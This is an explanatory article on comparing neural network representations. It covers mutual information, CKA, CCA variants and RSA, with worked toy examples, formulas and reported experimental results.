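# Comparing the representations of neural networks with mutual information

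## What is being compared, and what does mutual information measure?

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Researchers can use it to compare two neural networks by running the same inputs through both, recording each network's internal activity, and working out how much of the information about the inputs is present in both. The better-known methods, centered kernel alignment (CKA) and canonical correlation analysis (CCA), compare the geometry of the activity. Mutual information does not depend on geometry, so it can be high for two networks whose activity looks very different.

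### Two matrices with the same rows

A network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation, for every input. The vector of a layer's activations is that layer's representation of the input.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), compares two networks by running the same N inputs through both. For each network, the activations of one layer form a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. Row 17 of both matrices therefore belongs to the same picture or sentence, but the columns don't correspond, and their number may differ, with 512 in one matrix and 2,048 in the other. A similarity measure takes the two matrices and returns a single number. The two layers can also come from one network, in which case the number describes how the representation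 changes with depth.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed CKA for comparing representations in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), where they listed some questions that a good measure could help answer. Do networks of the same design, started from different random weights, learn similar representations? Do the layers of one architecture correspond to layers of another? How much do the representations change if the same architecture learns from different data? The first question has since grown into a conjecture, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) describes it, networks trained separately, with different objectives and data, tend towards similar representations that converge on one statistical model of reality. Testing this hypothesis requires a definition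 of "similar". Klabunde and colleagues mention more practical uses, including studies of width and depth, checks on knowledge distillation (training a small network to imitate a large one) and the design of ensembles.

Two networks can reach the same answers from dissimilar representations, so comparing their outputs can't replace comparing their representations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) likewise concludes that similar representations are sufficient for similar function but not necessary for it. Outputs would be simpler to compare because their columns already line up. In two classifiers, for example, the third output column might be the score for "cat" in both.

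### Why neurons cannot be matched by position

Subtracting one matrix from the other column by column fails as a comparison because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with the weights into and out of them, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and nothing makes two training runs with random initial weights arrive at the same one.

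Sorting the columns into the right order would not be enough either, since a feature represented by one neuron in the first network may be spread across several neurons in the second. The second cloud of activation vectors is then a rotated copy of the first. Kornblith and colleagues point out that if the initial weights come from a distribution that looks the same in every direction, as independent Gaussian weights do, rotating the activations leaves the distribution of possible training runs unchanged, so ordinary training does not favor one rotation over another. More generally, multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix M does not change the network's output if the next layer's weights are multiplied by the inverse of M, because the two cancel.

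Wang and colleagues (2018) tried to match neurons across two networks. They looked for groups of neurons in each network such that linear combinations of one group could reproduce the other, within a tolerance. Kornblith and colleagues report that the largest matching groups in the intermediate layers were very small.

A useful measure therefore has to give the same score before and after certain changes to a representation. The set of those changes is the measure's invariance, and which changes belong in it depends on the representation. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings (vectors that stand for words) in which one axis runs from "dark" to "bright". Rotating those vectors destroys the meaning of that axis, which matters to anyone interpreting them. The axes of most hidden layers have no agreed meaning, and researchers disagree about which changes beyond reordering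 and rotation a measure should ignore.

Neuroscientists had earlier faced a harder version of the matching problem when they tried to compare computational models with recordings of brain activity, because no one could say which unit of the model corresponded to which recorded cell or brain-scan voxel. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed comparing the dissimilarities between activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, lay out the three steps of this method, called RSA: measure the pattern that each stimulus evokes, tabulate the dissimilarity between the patterns for every pair of stimuli, and correlate one system's table with the other's. Both tables have one row and one column per stimulus, however many cells or units each system has, so the cells and units don't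 need to be matched. Mutual information also avoids the matching problem, but it compares the content of the representations instead of distances.

### Entropy and mutual information on eight pictures

Information theory is about random variables, but a trained network is usually deterministic. The randomness comes from the input. When an input X is drawn at random from the dataset, the pattern that a layer produces in response is also a random variable.

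Suppose the dataset consists of eight equally likely pictures. Each shows a circle or a square, which is red or blue and small or large. Layer A has two on-off units, the first for colour and the second for shape. Layer B also has two, the first for shape and the second for size. The last column of the table holds a scrambled version of layer B for later use.

| Picture | Layer A | Layer B | Layer B, scrambled |
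|---|---|---|---|
| small red circle | 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 |
| large red circle | 0 0 | 0 1 | 1 1 |
| small red square | 0 1 | 1 0 | 1 0 |
| large red square | 0 1 | 1 1 | 0 1 |
| small blue circle | 1 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 |
| large blue circle | 1 0 | 0 1 | 1 1 |
| small blue square | 1 1 | 1 0 | 1 0 |
| large blue square | 1 1 | 1 1 | 0 1 |

The entropy of a layer is the average uncertainty about which pattern it will produce:

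H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where the sum runs over the patterns a that can occur. Layer A has four patterns, each with probability 1/4, so H(A) = 2 bits. Layer B also has 2 bits and the picture itself has 3. (With natural logarithms in place of base 2 the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

Conditional entropy, H(A|B), is the uncertainty about A that remains for someone who has already seen B. If B shows "circle, small", the picture is either the red or the blue one, and A has two equally likely patterns left. The same holds for every other pattern of B, so H(A|B) = 1 bit. Mutual information is the difference that seeing B has made:

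I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B).

The first form gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which is the shape. The second uses the entropy of the two patterns taken together, which is 3 bits because A and B together identify the picture, so it also gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit. The second form also shows that mutual information is symmetric, meaning that B reduces the uncertainty about A by exactly as much as A reduces the uncertainty about B.

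Mutual information is zero only if the two variables are independent. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, contrast this with linear correlation, which can be zero even when the variables are strongly dependent. Let a number u be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let v be its square. The correlation between u and v is zero, but u determines v, so their mutual information is the whole entropy of v, 0.92 bits. For continuous variables, such as real activations, probability densities replace the probabilities and integrals replace the sums, which causes problems when the layers are deterministic.

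One bit in common does not tell us what else each layer holds. For that there is conditional mutual information, the information that one variable gives about another beyond what a third already gives:

I(X;A|B) = H(X|B) − H(X|A,B).

Layer B narrows the picture down to two candidates, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and adding layer A leaves none. So layer A holds 1 bit about the input that layer B lacks, the colour. I(X;B|A) is also 1 bit, because layer B holds the size, which layer A lacks.

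### Putting the number on a scale

Raw mutual information is hard to compare across pairs of layers because it tends to be larger when the layers have more entropy. Suppose a third layer, C, gives each of the eight pictures its own pattern. It has 3 bits of entropy and shares 2 bits with layer A, twice what B shares with A. But C would share all the information in any other layer, because it discards nothing about which picture was shown. In *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces*, Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett (2024) warn against treating such a total as a measure of quality, because the value of a representation lies partly in what it discards.

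Their paper takes its measures from work on clustering. Layer A in effect sorts the eight pictures into four pairs, and layer B sorts them into four different pairs. Mutual information compares the two sortings, ignoring the groups' labels and the number of units that carry them. The clustering literature had two ways of putting the result on a fixed scale.

Normalized mutual information (NMI) divides by an average of the two entropies. Murphy and colleagues trace it to Strehl and Ghosh (2002), who used the geometric mean. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, use the arithmetic mean:

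NMI(A,B) = 2 I(A;B) / (H(A) + H(B)).

Both versions give the same score for layers A and B, 0.5, because the two layers have equal entropy. For A and C, the arithmetic mean gives 0.80 and the geometric mean gives 0.82, so anyone comparing scores from two papers needs to know which mean each used. In both versions, a score of 1 means that each layer's pattern determines the other's.

Variation of information (VI) is a distance, and counts what the two layers do not share:

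VI(A,B) = H(A) + H(B) − 2 I(A;B) = H(A|B) + H(B|A).

Here VI is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits, the colour plus the size. Whenever the input determines both patterns, as it does here, VI equals the sum of the two conditional terms above, I(X;A|B) + I(X;B|A). Meilă introduced the name in 2003 for comparing clusterings, though Murphy and colleagues note that Shannon had recognised the quantity as a distance in 1953. VI obeys the triangle inequality. A is 1 bit from C and C is 1 bit from B, so A can be at most 2 bits from B.

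NMI and VI are both symmetric, so they can't show which of two layers has more information. C contains all of A's information plus one more bit, the size, but the two scores show only that the match is imperfect. The conditional entropies show that C has more, since the entropy of A given C is 0 bits and the entropy of C given A is 1 bit.

### Why re-encoding makes no difference

The property that sets mutual information apart from geometric measures follows from a theorem called the data processing inequality. Suppose that a variable W depends on U only through V, so that the three form a chain U → V → W. Then

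I(U;W) ≤ I(U;V).

Processing V, whether randomly or deterministically, cannot add information about U. If W is the result of the processing, the information that V and W jointly give about U equals both I(U;V) + I(U;W|V) and I(U;W) + I(U;V|W). The term I(U;W|V) is zero because W gives no further information about U once V is known, and I(U;V|W) cannot be negative, so I(U;W) ≤ I(U;V).

In a plain feedforward network, where each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, information about the input therefore cannot increase with depth. The theorem also applies to comparisons between networks. Two separately trained networks are connected only through their common input, so A, X and B form a chain. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that two representations cannot share more information with each other than either shares with the input. In the example, A and B share 1 bit, and each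 shares 2 bits with the picture.

Replacing A with g(A), where g is any invertible map, leaves the mutual information unchanged. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove this by applying the inequality twice. Since g(A) is computed from A, I(g(A);B) ≤ I(A;B). Since A can be recovered from g(A) by undoing g, I(A;B) ≤ I(g(A);B). The two quantities must therefore be equal, and the same argument works for B. Kraskov and colleagues prove the continuous version for smooth invertible maps. Stretching the space changes the joint density and the separate densities by the same factors, which cancel in the ratio inside the logarithm. The result covers reordering, rotation, rescaling and multiplication by an invertible matrix, as well as invertible nonlinear codes of any complexity. Mutual information falls only when information is destroyed, as Schlesinger and colleagues point out. For example, deleting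 the shape unit from layer B removes the shared bit.

In the scrambled column of the table, layer B's second unit still gives the size, but its first is now on for a small square or a large circle and off otherwise. No unit of scrambled B correlates with any unit of A, so a neuron-by-neuron comparison would find no relationship between the layers. But the scrambling is invertible, so the two units together still determine the shape, and the mutual information with layer A is still exactly 1 bit.

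Scrambling layer B changes its RSA score with layer A but not its mutual information with layer A. Here RSA measures the distance between two pictures as the number of units on which they differ, then correlates the two layers' distances over all 28 pairs of pictures. The correlation is 0.30 for layers A and B but −0.40 for layer A and scrambled B, although the scrambled layer distinguishes the same pictures as before. Whether that drop is a mistake depends on what the comparison is for. In the original layer B, a later neuron can read the shape from one unit. In the scrambled version, the shape is the exclusive-or of two units, which no single linear threshold neuron can compute.

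## How do CKA and CCA work, and how are they related to mutual information?

Like RSA, CKA compares two tables with one row and one column per input, but the entries are inner products instead of distances. CCA looks for directions in the two layers along which the activations correlate. In general, neither measures mutual information, but if two representations are jointly Gaussian, the correlations that CCA finds determine the mutual information exactly. In this case, it is also easy to see what CKA takes into account that CCA and mutual information ignore.

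### Linear CKA in three steps

Layers A and B from the picture example are small enough to compare by hand. We first centre the activations by subtracting each neuron's average over the dataset. Every neuron is on for half of the eight pictures, so its centred activation is −1/2 or 1/2.

The second step is to take the inner product of the centred activation vectors for every pair of pictures, multiplying unit by unit and adding the results. In layer A, the inner product is 1/2 if two pictures have the same colour and shape, 0 if they share only one of these features, and −1/2 if they share neither. These values form an 8 × 8 table, K. Layer B gives a table of the same size, L, which depends on shape and size in the same way.

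The third step is to multiply the tables entry by entry, add up the 64 products, and divide by a term that measures how strongly each table overlaps with itself:

CKA = Σ K(i,j) L(i,j) / √( Σ K(i,j)² · Σ L(i,j)² ).

The overlap between K and L is 4 and each table's overlap with itself is 8, so CKA is 4/8 = 0.5. The score is 1 if the two tables are proportional.

Kornblith and colleagues point out that the same numerator has a second reading. If X and Y are the centred activation matrices, then

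Σ K(i,j) L(i,j) = ‖YᵀX‖²,

where the right-hand side is the sum of the squared inner products between every neuron of one layer and every neuron of the other. Comparing how two layers arrange the inputs therefore amounts to adding up how strongly their neurons covary. In the example only the two shape units covary. Scrambling layer B removes that covariance, so linear CKA drops to 0 although the mutual information is unchanged.

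### Kernels and independence

Linear CKA detects only linear relationships between neurons. To detect others, one can replace the inner product with a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two activation vectors. A common choice is the RBF kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the vectors and the width σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If K and L now hold the uncentred kernel values for n inputs, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is

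HSIC(K,L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)².

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and H is the centring matrix, with 1 − 1/n on its diagonal and −1/n everywhere else. CKA is HSIC(K,L) divided by the square root of HSIC(K,K) · HSIC(L,L). The division removes the effect of multiplying all of a layer's activations by a constant.

Gretton and colleagues (2005) designed HSIC as a test of independence. A kernel is equivalent to an inner product between lists of features computed from the activations, and HSIC adds up the squared covariances between the features of one layer and those of the other. With a linear kernel, the features are just the neurons. With a universal kernel, such as the RBF kernel, the features can approximate any continuous function of the activations. If HSIC with a universal kernel is zero, no function of one layer covaries with any function of the other, so the layers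 are independent. A linear kernel doesn't guarantee this. For example, the variables u and v = u² from the previous section have a linear HSIC of zero, although u determines v.

Kornblith and colleagues add that HSIC is not an estimator of mutual information, even with a universal kernel. Both quantities measure how far the joint distribution of two variables is from what it would be if they were independent. Mutual information averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two distributions, whereas HSIC measures a distance between them that depends on the kernel. They are zero in the same cases, but a positive HSIC can't be converted into a number of bits of mutual information. For u and v, CKA with an RBF kernel is 0.26 if σ is 1 and 0.06 if σ is 2, while the mutual information does not depend on σ.

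### CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

CCA takes a weighted sum of neurons from each layer, choosing the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the dataset. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. CCA then repeats this with new pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the narrower layer has no directions left. The usual similarity score is the average of the ρᵢ or of their squares. For layers A and B, the two shape units have a correlation of 1 and the remaining pair, colour and size, has a correlation of 0, so both averages are 0.5.

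This average gives a direction that barely varies as much weight as the one that varies most. Raghu and colleagues (2017) considered much of the low-variance activity to be noise and proposed singular vector CCA (SVCCA). SVCCA first uses principal component analysis to find the directions of greatest variance in each layer, and keeps enough of them to explain a fixed share of the total variance, usually 99%. The score is the mean canonical correlation between the two reduced layers.

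Morcos and colleagues (2018) instead kept all the directions and weighted them, which gives projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA):

PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|.

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum in the first layer, scaled to unit length, and xⱼ is the activity of that layer's j-th neuron. The weight given to hᵢ is large if hᵢ accounts for much of the neurons' activity. Klabunde and colleagues note that these weights come from only one of the two layers, so swapping the layers can change the score.

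Linear CKA also weights directions by variance, but it does so for both layers. Kornblith and colleagues show this by writing the two measures in terms of principal components:

mean squared CCA = Σ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p

linear CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / √( Σ λᵢ² · Σ μⱼ² ).

The sums in the numerators run over all pairs of components. The vector uᵢ holds the values of the first layer's i-th component over the dataset, scaled to unit length, and λᵢ is proportional to the variance that component explains. The symbols vⱼ and μⱼ are the same quantities for the second layer, and p is the width of the narrower layer. If the components within each layer all explain the same amount of variance and the layers have the same width, the two formulas give the same value.

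### The exact link for Gaussian representations

Suppose the activations of layers A and B together follow a Gaussian distribution. The entropy of a Gaussian vector with n components depends only on its covariance matrix Σ, as *There and Back Again* (2026) recalls, and equals ½ ln((2πe)ⁿ det Σ). Putting this into I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B) makes the factors of 2πe cancel, and *Dynamical information synergy in biochemical signaling networks* (2023) gives what is left:

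I(A;B) = ½ ln( det Σ_A · det Σ_B / det Σ ),

where Σ_A and Σ_B are the covariance matrices of the two layers and Σ is that of all their neurons together.

Since invertible maps leave mutual information unchanged, we can choose more convenient coordinates. Rescale and rotate each layer so that its coordinates are the weighted sums found by CCA, each with variance 1. Within a layer these coordinates do not correlate, so det Σ_A and det Σ_B are both 1. Between the layers, the i-th coordinate of A correlates only with the i-th coordinate of B, and the correlation is ρᵢ. The joint matrix Σ therefore splits into separate 2 × 2 blocks with 1s on the diagonal and ρᵢ off it. Each block has determinant 1 − ρᵢ², and det Σ is their product. This gives the form found in *Database Alignment with Gaussian Features* (2019):

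I(A;B) = −½ Σ ln(1 − ρᵢ²).

In *On the Distribution of the Information Density of Gaussian Random Vectors*, Huffmann and Mittelbach (2021) credit the result to Gelfand and Yaglom, with later extensions by Pinsker.

If there is only one pair of directions, mutual information increases with the squared correlation, so both give the same ranking of any set of comparisons. With several pairs, the rankings can differ. Correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 give a mean squared CCA of 0.41, and so do two correlations of 0.64. The mutual information is 0.835 nats in the first case but only 0.53 in the second, because the logarithm gives extra weight to strong correlations, and a correlation's contribution to mutual information grows without limit as it approaches 1.

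Real activations are rarely Gaussian. Many networks, for instance, set negative activations to zero, so many activations have exactly the same value. *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) shows that CCA's decomposition into pairs holds for any distribution, but in general the pairs are only uncorrelated, not independent, so adding up their contributions does not give the mutual information. For a trained network, the formula gives the mutual information of a Gaussian with the same covariances. This may be far from the mutual information of the layers themselves, as with u and v, for which the formula gives zero.

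### How variance changes the scores

Take two jointly Gaussian layers with two neurons each. Neuron 1 of one layer correlates with neuron 1 of the other at 0.9, neuron 2 correlates with neuron 2 at 0.1, and no other pair correlates. The mutual information is

−½ (ln 0.19 + ln 0.99) ≈ 0.835 nats,

and the variances do not appear in it. For linear CKA they matter a great deal. If neuron 1 has variance 100 and neuron 2 has variance 1 in both layers, the covariances between the layers are 0.9 × 100 = 90 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so

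CKA = (90² + 0.1²) / (100² + 1²) ≈ 0.81.

With the variances swapped, the covariances are 0.9 and 10, and CKA falls to 100.81/10,001, or about 0.01.

| Measure | Strong correlation has variance 100 | Strong correlation has variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.835 | 0.835 |
| Mean squared CCA | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| PWCCA | 0.83 | 0.17 |
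| Linear CKA | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The larger of the two shared directions explains just over 99% of the variance, so SVCCA discards the other and gives the most extreme result. CKA gives the lowest score in the last column because it multiplies the variances from both layers.

The two layers share the same information in both columns. A sufficiently precise linear decoder could turn one case into the other by rescaling the neurons. The low CKA score means that the pairs of inputs that are far apart differ between the layers, since the high-variance neuron determines most of the distances.

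### Three levels of invariance

The measures differ in which changes to a layer's activations leave them unchanged. Linear CKA stays the same if one rotates or reflects the activations, reorders the neurons, or multiplies all activations by the same number. CCA also stays the same if one multiplies the activations by any invertible matrix, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. Mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation, including nonlinear ones. The scrambling of layer B is invertible and nonlinear, so it leaves mutual information unchanged but lowers mean squared CCA from 0.5 to 0.

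SVCCA and PWCCA do not fit neatly into this order. An invertible matrix can change which directions SVCCA keeps, and so change its score. PWCCA's weights are sums of absolute values over neurons, so even a rotation can change them.

A measure with a wider invariance treats more pairs of representations as identical. Raghu and colleagues argued for ignoring every invertible linear map because the next layer of the network can undo it. Kornblith and colleagues argued for the narrowest of the three levels of invariance.

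Let X and Y be the n × p activation matrices of two layers with p neurons on n inputs, and suppose both have rank n, which requires p ≥ n. Then any similarity measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps gives X and Y the same similarity to every third representation Z. To prove this, we can add p − n rows to X to make a square invertible matrix X′, and do the same for Y to get Y′. The matrix M = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and satisfies XM = Y. Since the measure is invariant to M, X and Y have the same similarity to Z.

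Even if Y were pure noise, it would score the same as a trained layer here, because when there are no more inputs than neurons, some linear map can move the inputs from any arrangement to any other. CCA on centred data has this problem slightly earlier, finding perfect correlations between any two full-rank layers with n − 1 neurons. Kornblith and colleagues note that some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than there are training examples, so even the whole training set would be too small for the comparison. The theorem also covers mutual information, but their main objection to mutual information concerns layers that are deterministic functions of the same input.

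They also argue that gradient descent learns fastest along the input directions with the most variance, so stretching a layer's activations changes what the following layers learn, while rotating them doesn't necessarily. The large principal components of separately trained networks also resemble each other. A measure that ignores stretching would miss this resemblance, because it gives the same score to networks that match only in their large components as to networks that match only in their small ones. Distances between activations have also proved useful in tasks such as transferring the style of one picture to another.

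These arguments show that variance carries information about how a network learned, but not that its later layers depend on variance to the same degree. Davari and colleagues have since shown that one can deliberately raise or lower CKA without changing what a network does.

### Matching the layers of ten networks

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer design, trained from different random initial weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another and counted a success if the two were in the same position. They left out the output layer, so picking one of the remaining nine at random would succeed about 11% of the time.

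| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| CKA, RBF kernel, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 80.6% |
| CKA, RBF kernel, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1% |
| CKA, RBF kernel, σ = 0.8 × median distance | 99.3% |

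Linear regression here measures the share of one layer's variance that a linear map from the other layer can predict. It weights directions by their variance in the predicted layer but not in the other, and its result falls between those of CCA and CKA. Linear HSIC and linear CKA give different results only because CKA is normalized. Without normalization, layers with large activations get high scores whatever they are compared with.

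The test did not include mutual information. It also assumes that layers in the same position should be the most similar. This is reasonable for networks with identical designs, but it favours measures that detect whatever training reproduces from run to run, including variance.

CCA did much better in a second experiment, on ten Transformers trained to translate English into German. Kornblith and colleagues compared their twelve encoder sublayers on 75,804 tokens, using activations from four points in each sublayer. Depending on the point, mean squared CCA matched 87.8% to 95.3% of the sublayers, and linear CKA matched 73.6% to 95.6%. CCA had the higher score at three of the four points. Unlike the layers of the convolutional networks, the sublayers all had the same width, so differences in width could not distort the CCA scores. CCA's near-total failure on CIFAR-10 therefore does not generalize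 to all trained networks. CCA still missed a consistent difference in the scale of activations between the two types of sublayer, as its invariance implies.

### CKA's own problem with small datasets

CKA avoids the theorem's limitation, but the formulas above also give inflated scores when neurons outnumber inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the linear CKA of two matrices of independent random numbers. If both have P columns and N rows, it simplifies to

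CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1).

Two layers of 2,000 neurons filled with unrelated noise would score about 0.95 on 100 inputs, and still 0.17 on 10,000. The diagonals of the two tables inflate the score. An input's inner product with itself is always positive, and in wide layers of noise it is far larger than its inner product with any other input. Both tables therefore have large diagonals and small entries elsewhere, so they overlap strongly.

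Song and colleagues derived an unbiased estimator of HSIC that removes the diagonals. If K̃ and L̃ are the uncentred tables with zeros on the diagonal, and 1 is a column of n ones, then

HSIC_u = [ tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n−1)(n−2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1)/(n−2) ] / (n(n−3)).

The last two terms in the numerator do the centring. Replacing HSIC with HSIC_u gives debiased CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues adopted in an updated version of their paper. Debiased CKA averages close to zero for unrelated layers and can be negative.

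The correction makes a large difference on brain data. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe used CKA to compare two image-recognition networks with brain scans of three people who had seen the same 720 pictures. As a baseline, they recomputed the scores after randomly shuffling which brain response went with which picture. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct pairing than for the shuffled one, so most of the score had nothing to do with which picture a person saw. Debiased CKA was about zero after shuffling and positive, though small, for the correct pairing. It also reproduced an established pattern in which early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers. With magnetic recordings of brain activity instead of scans, debiased CKA showed no similarity.

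Debiased CKA, by contrast, underestimates similarity if the neurons are a small sample. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show this in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, and find that the error grows with the number of dimensions over which the activity spreads. In one simulation, two populations have a true CKA of 1 and activity spread evenly over 300 dimensions. Their formula predicts a debiased score of about 0.40 for samples of 200 neurons from each. They propose an estimator that corrects for the sampling of both inputs and neurons. The correction for neurons matters most for brain recordings, since researchers can usually record every neuron of an artificial layer.

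Even if the score for each pair of layers is unbiased, reporting only the highest of many scores can mislead. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, which makes a high maximum more likely by chance. They propose a correction that works for any similarity measure. They shuffle the pairing of inputs many times, repeat the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best pair of layers, and set a threshold that few shuffled scores exceed. Scores below the threshold become zero, and the rest are rescaled so that the maximum is still 1. After this correction, most of the evidence from CKA and similar global measures that larger networks converge on the same representation disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which inputs are nearest neighbours.

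## When do mutual information and CKA disagree?

Mutual information can be complete while CKA is zero, and CKA can be high after half the information has gone. Four equally likely inputs are enough to show both. Suppose that three networks, unrelated to the layers of the picture example, each have a layer with a single unit:

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
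| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A and B both give every input its own value, so each determines the other. Their mutual information is 2 bits and their NMI is 1. After centring, A's activations are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and B's are −0.5, 1.5, −1.5 and 0.5. Their products for each input are 0.75, −0.75, −0.75 and 0.75, which add up to zero, so the linear CKA of A and B is 0.

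C gives inputs 1 and 2 the same value, and likewise inputs 3 and 4, so it keeps only 1 of A's 2 bits of information. Their NMI is 2 × 1/(2 + 1) = 0.67. For layers with one unit, linear CKA is the squared correlation, which is 0.8 for A and C.

B is the better match for A by mutual information, but C is the better match by CKA. A later neuron with a single threshold can compute C's output from A by checking whether A's value is above 1.5. It can't compute C's output from B, because B has odd values for inputs 1 and 2 and even values for inputs 3 and 4.

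### Two filters and every 4 × 4 image

Schlesinger and colleagues found the same disagreement in a setting small enough to compute the mutual information exactly. They wanted to know whether a layer is equivariant, meaning that rotating the input always changes the layer's output by a fixed invertible rule:

f(gx) = ρ(g) f(x),

where g is the rotation and ρ(g) is the rule. In a hidden layer the rule is usually unknown. But if one exists, the outputs for the original and the rotated images determine each other, so their NMI must be 1. The comparison is therefore between two sets of outputs from one layer instead of between two networks. An NMI below 1 rules out equivariance. An NMI of 1 does not prove it, since a one-to-one match need not follow the way rotations combine.

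"Comparing the representations of neural networks with mutual information" used a dataset of all 65,536 possible 4 × 4 images with two pixel values. It passed every image through one of two standard filters. The Laplacian filter is equivariant under quarter turns because it compares each pixel with its neighbours equally in all directions, while Sobel-X is not equivariant because it measures only how brightness changes from left to right. The filtered pixels were then made binary and summed within each 2 × 2 quadrant, giving four numbers per image. A quarter turn only rearranges the four sums, so this step preserves equivariance.

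For the Laplacian, NMI was 1 at 90°, 180° and 270°. For Sobel-X it was 0.1954 at 90° and 270° but 1 at 180°, because a half turn swaps left and right, which changes the sign of the output. A method that tests whether the output rotates with the image would report a large error at 180°, even though the sign change loses no information.

They then re-encoded the filter outputs in several ways. The table combines results from three of their experiments. H is the entropy of the outputs, so MI/H is 1 if no information is lost.

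| Output | MI/H | Linear CKA | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian, unchanged | 1.000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Laplacian, bits reordered | 1.000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Laplacian, outputs relabelled | 1.000 | 0.0376 | 0.2597 |
| Sobel-X, unchanged | 0.195 | 0.0021 | about 0.09 |
| Shuffled baseline for the unchanged Laplacian | 0.111 | 0.002 or less | 0.0387 |

Relabelling replaces each distinct output with another, so images that shared an output still share one. The mutual information stays at 7.32 bits, the full entropy, while linear CKA falls by over 96%. The remaining CKA still reflects some of the relationship, since the shuffled baselines in that experiment were all below 0.001.

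SVCCA makes the same mistake as CKA does with networks B and C. It gave the lossless relabelling a score of 0.26, but gave 0.50 to a re-encoding that destroyed information by mapping many outputs to one. It did better with an invertible linear map that stretched some directions far more than others, where its score stayed at 1.0000 while CKA's fell.

CKA can stay fairly high under an invertible nonlinear code. Schlesinger and colleagues also tried a code whose output was part linear mixture of the original values and part squared mixtures. Such squares are common in real networks, for example when a layer computes a feature's magnitude. Linear CKA was 0.74 and RBF CKA 0.86, compared with less than 0.01 for Sobel-X under the same code. How far CKA falls depends on how much of the original arrangement of distances the code preserves.

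### Mutual information at full precision

In these results mutual information looks like the better measure, but they depend on the quadrant sums. Even with them, random pairings of the Laplacian's outputs gave 11% of the full score. Schlesinger and colleagues repeated the comparison without the sums, keeping all 16 bits of each filtered image:

| Output | Distinct outputs | MI, true pairing (bits) | MI, shuffled pairing (bits) |
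|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian, quadrant sums | 486 | 7.32 | 0.82 |
| Laplacian, 16 bits | 45,707 | at most 15.5 | 14.37 |
| Sobel-X, quadrant sums | 139 | 1.27 | 0.20 |
| Sobel-X, 16 bits | about 1,225 | 4.61 | 2.61 |
| No filter, 16 bits | 65,536 | 16.00 | 16.00 |

With no filter, every image has a unique pattern. Shuffling the pairing still matches each pattern with exactly one other, so the mutual information is 16 bits whether the pairing is correct or random. The Laplacian behaves similarly because it has 45,707 outputs for 65,536 images, or about 1.4 images per output, so most random pairings are nearly one-to-one. Since the entropy of 45,707 outputs is at most log₂ 45,707 ≈ 15.5 bits, the mutual information for the true pairing can exceed that for the shuffled one by at most 1.1 bits. For Sobel-X, the difference is 2.0 bits. Subtracting the shuffled baseline would therefore rank Sobel-X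 above the Laplacian, even though only the Laplacian is equivariant.

The four-input example has the same weakness. All 24 ways of pairing A's values with B's give 2 bits, so this result shows only that each network gives the four inputs different values. CKA is no more reliable with so few inputs, since a third of all pairings of A with C give 0.8. But CKA's baseline can fall towards zero as the number of inputs grows, whereas the baseline for mutual information stays high as long as most outputs are unique. Continuous activations are the extreme case because they almost never repeat.

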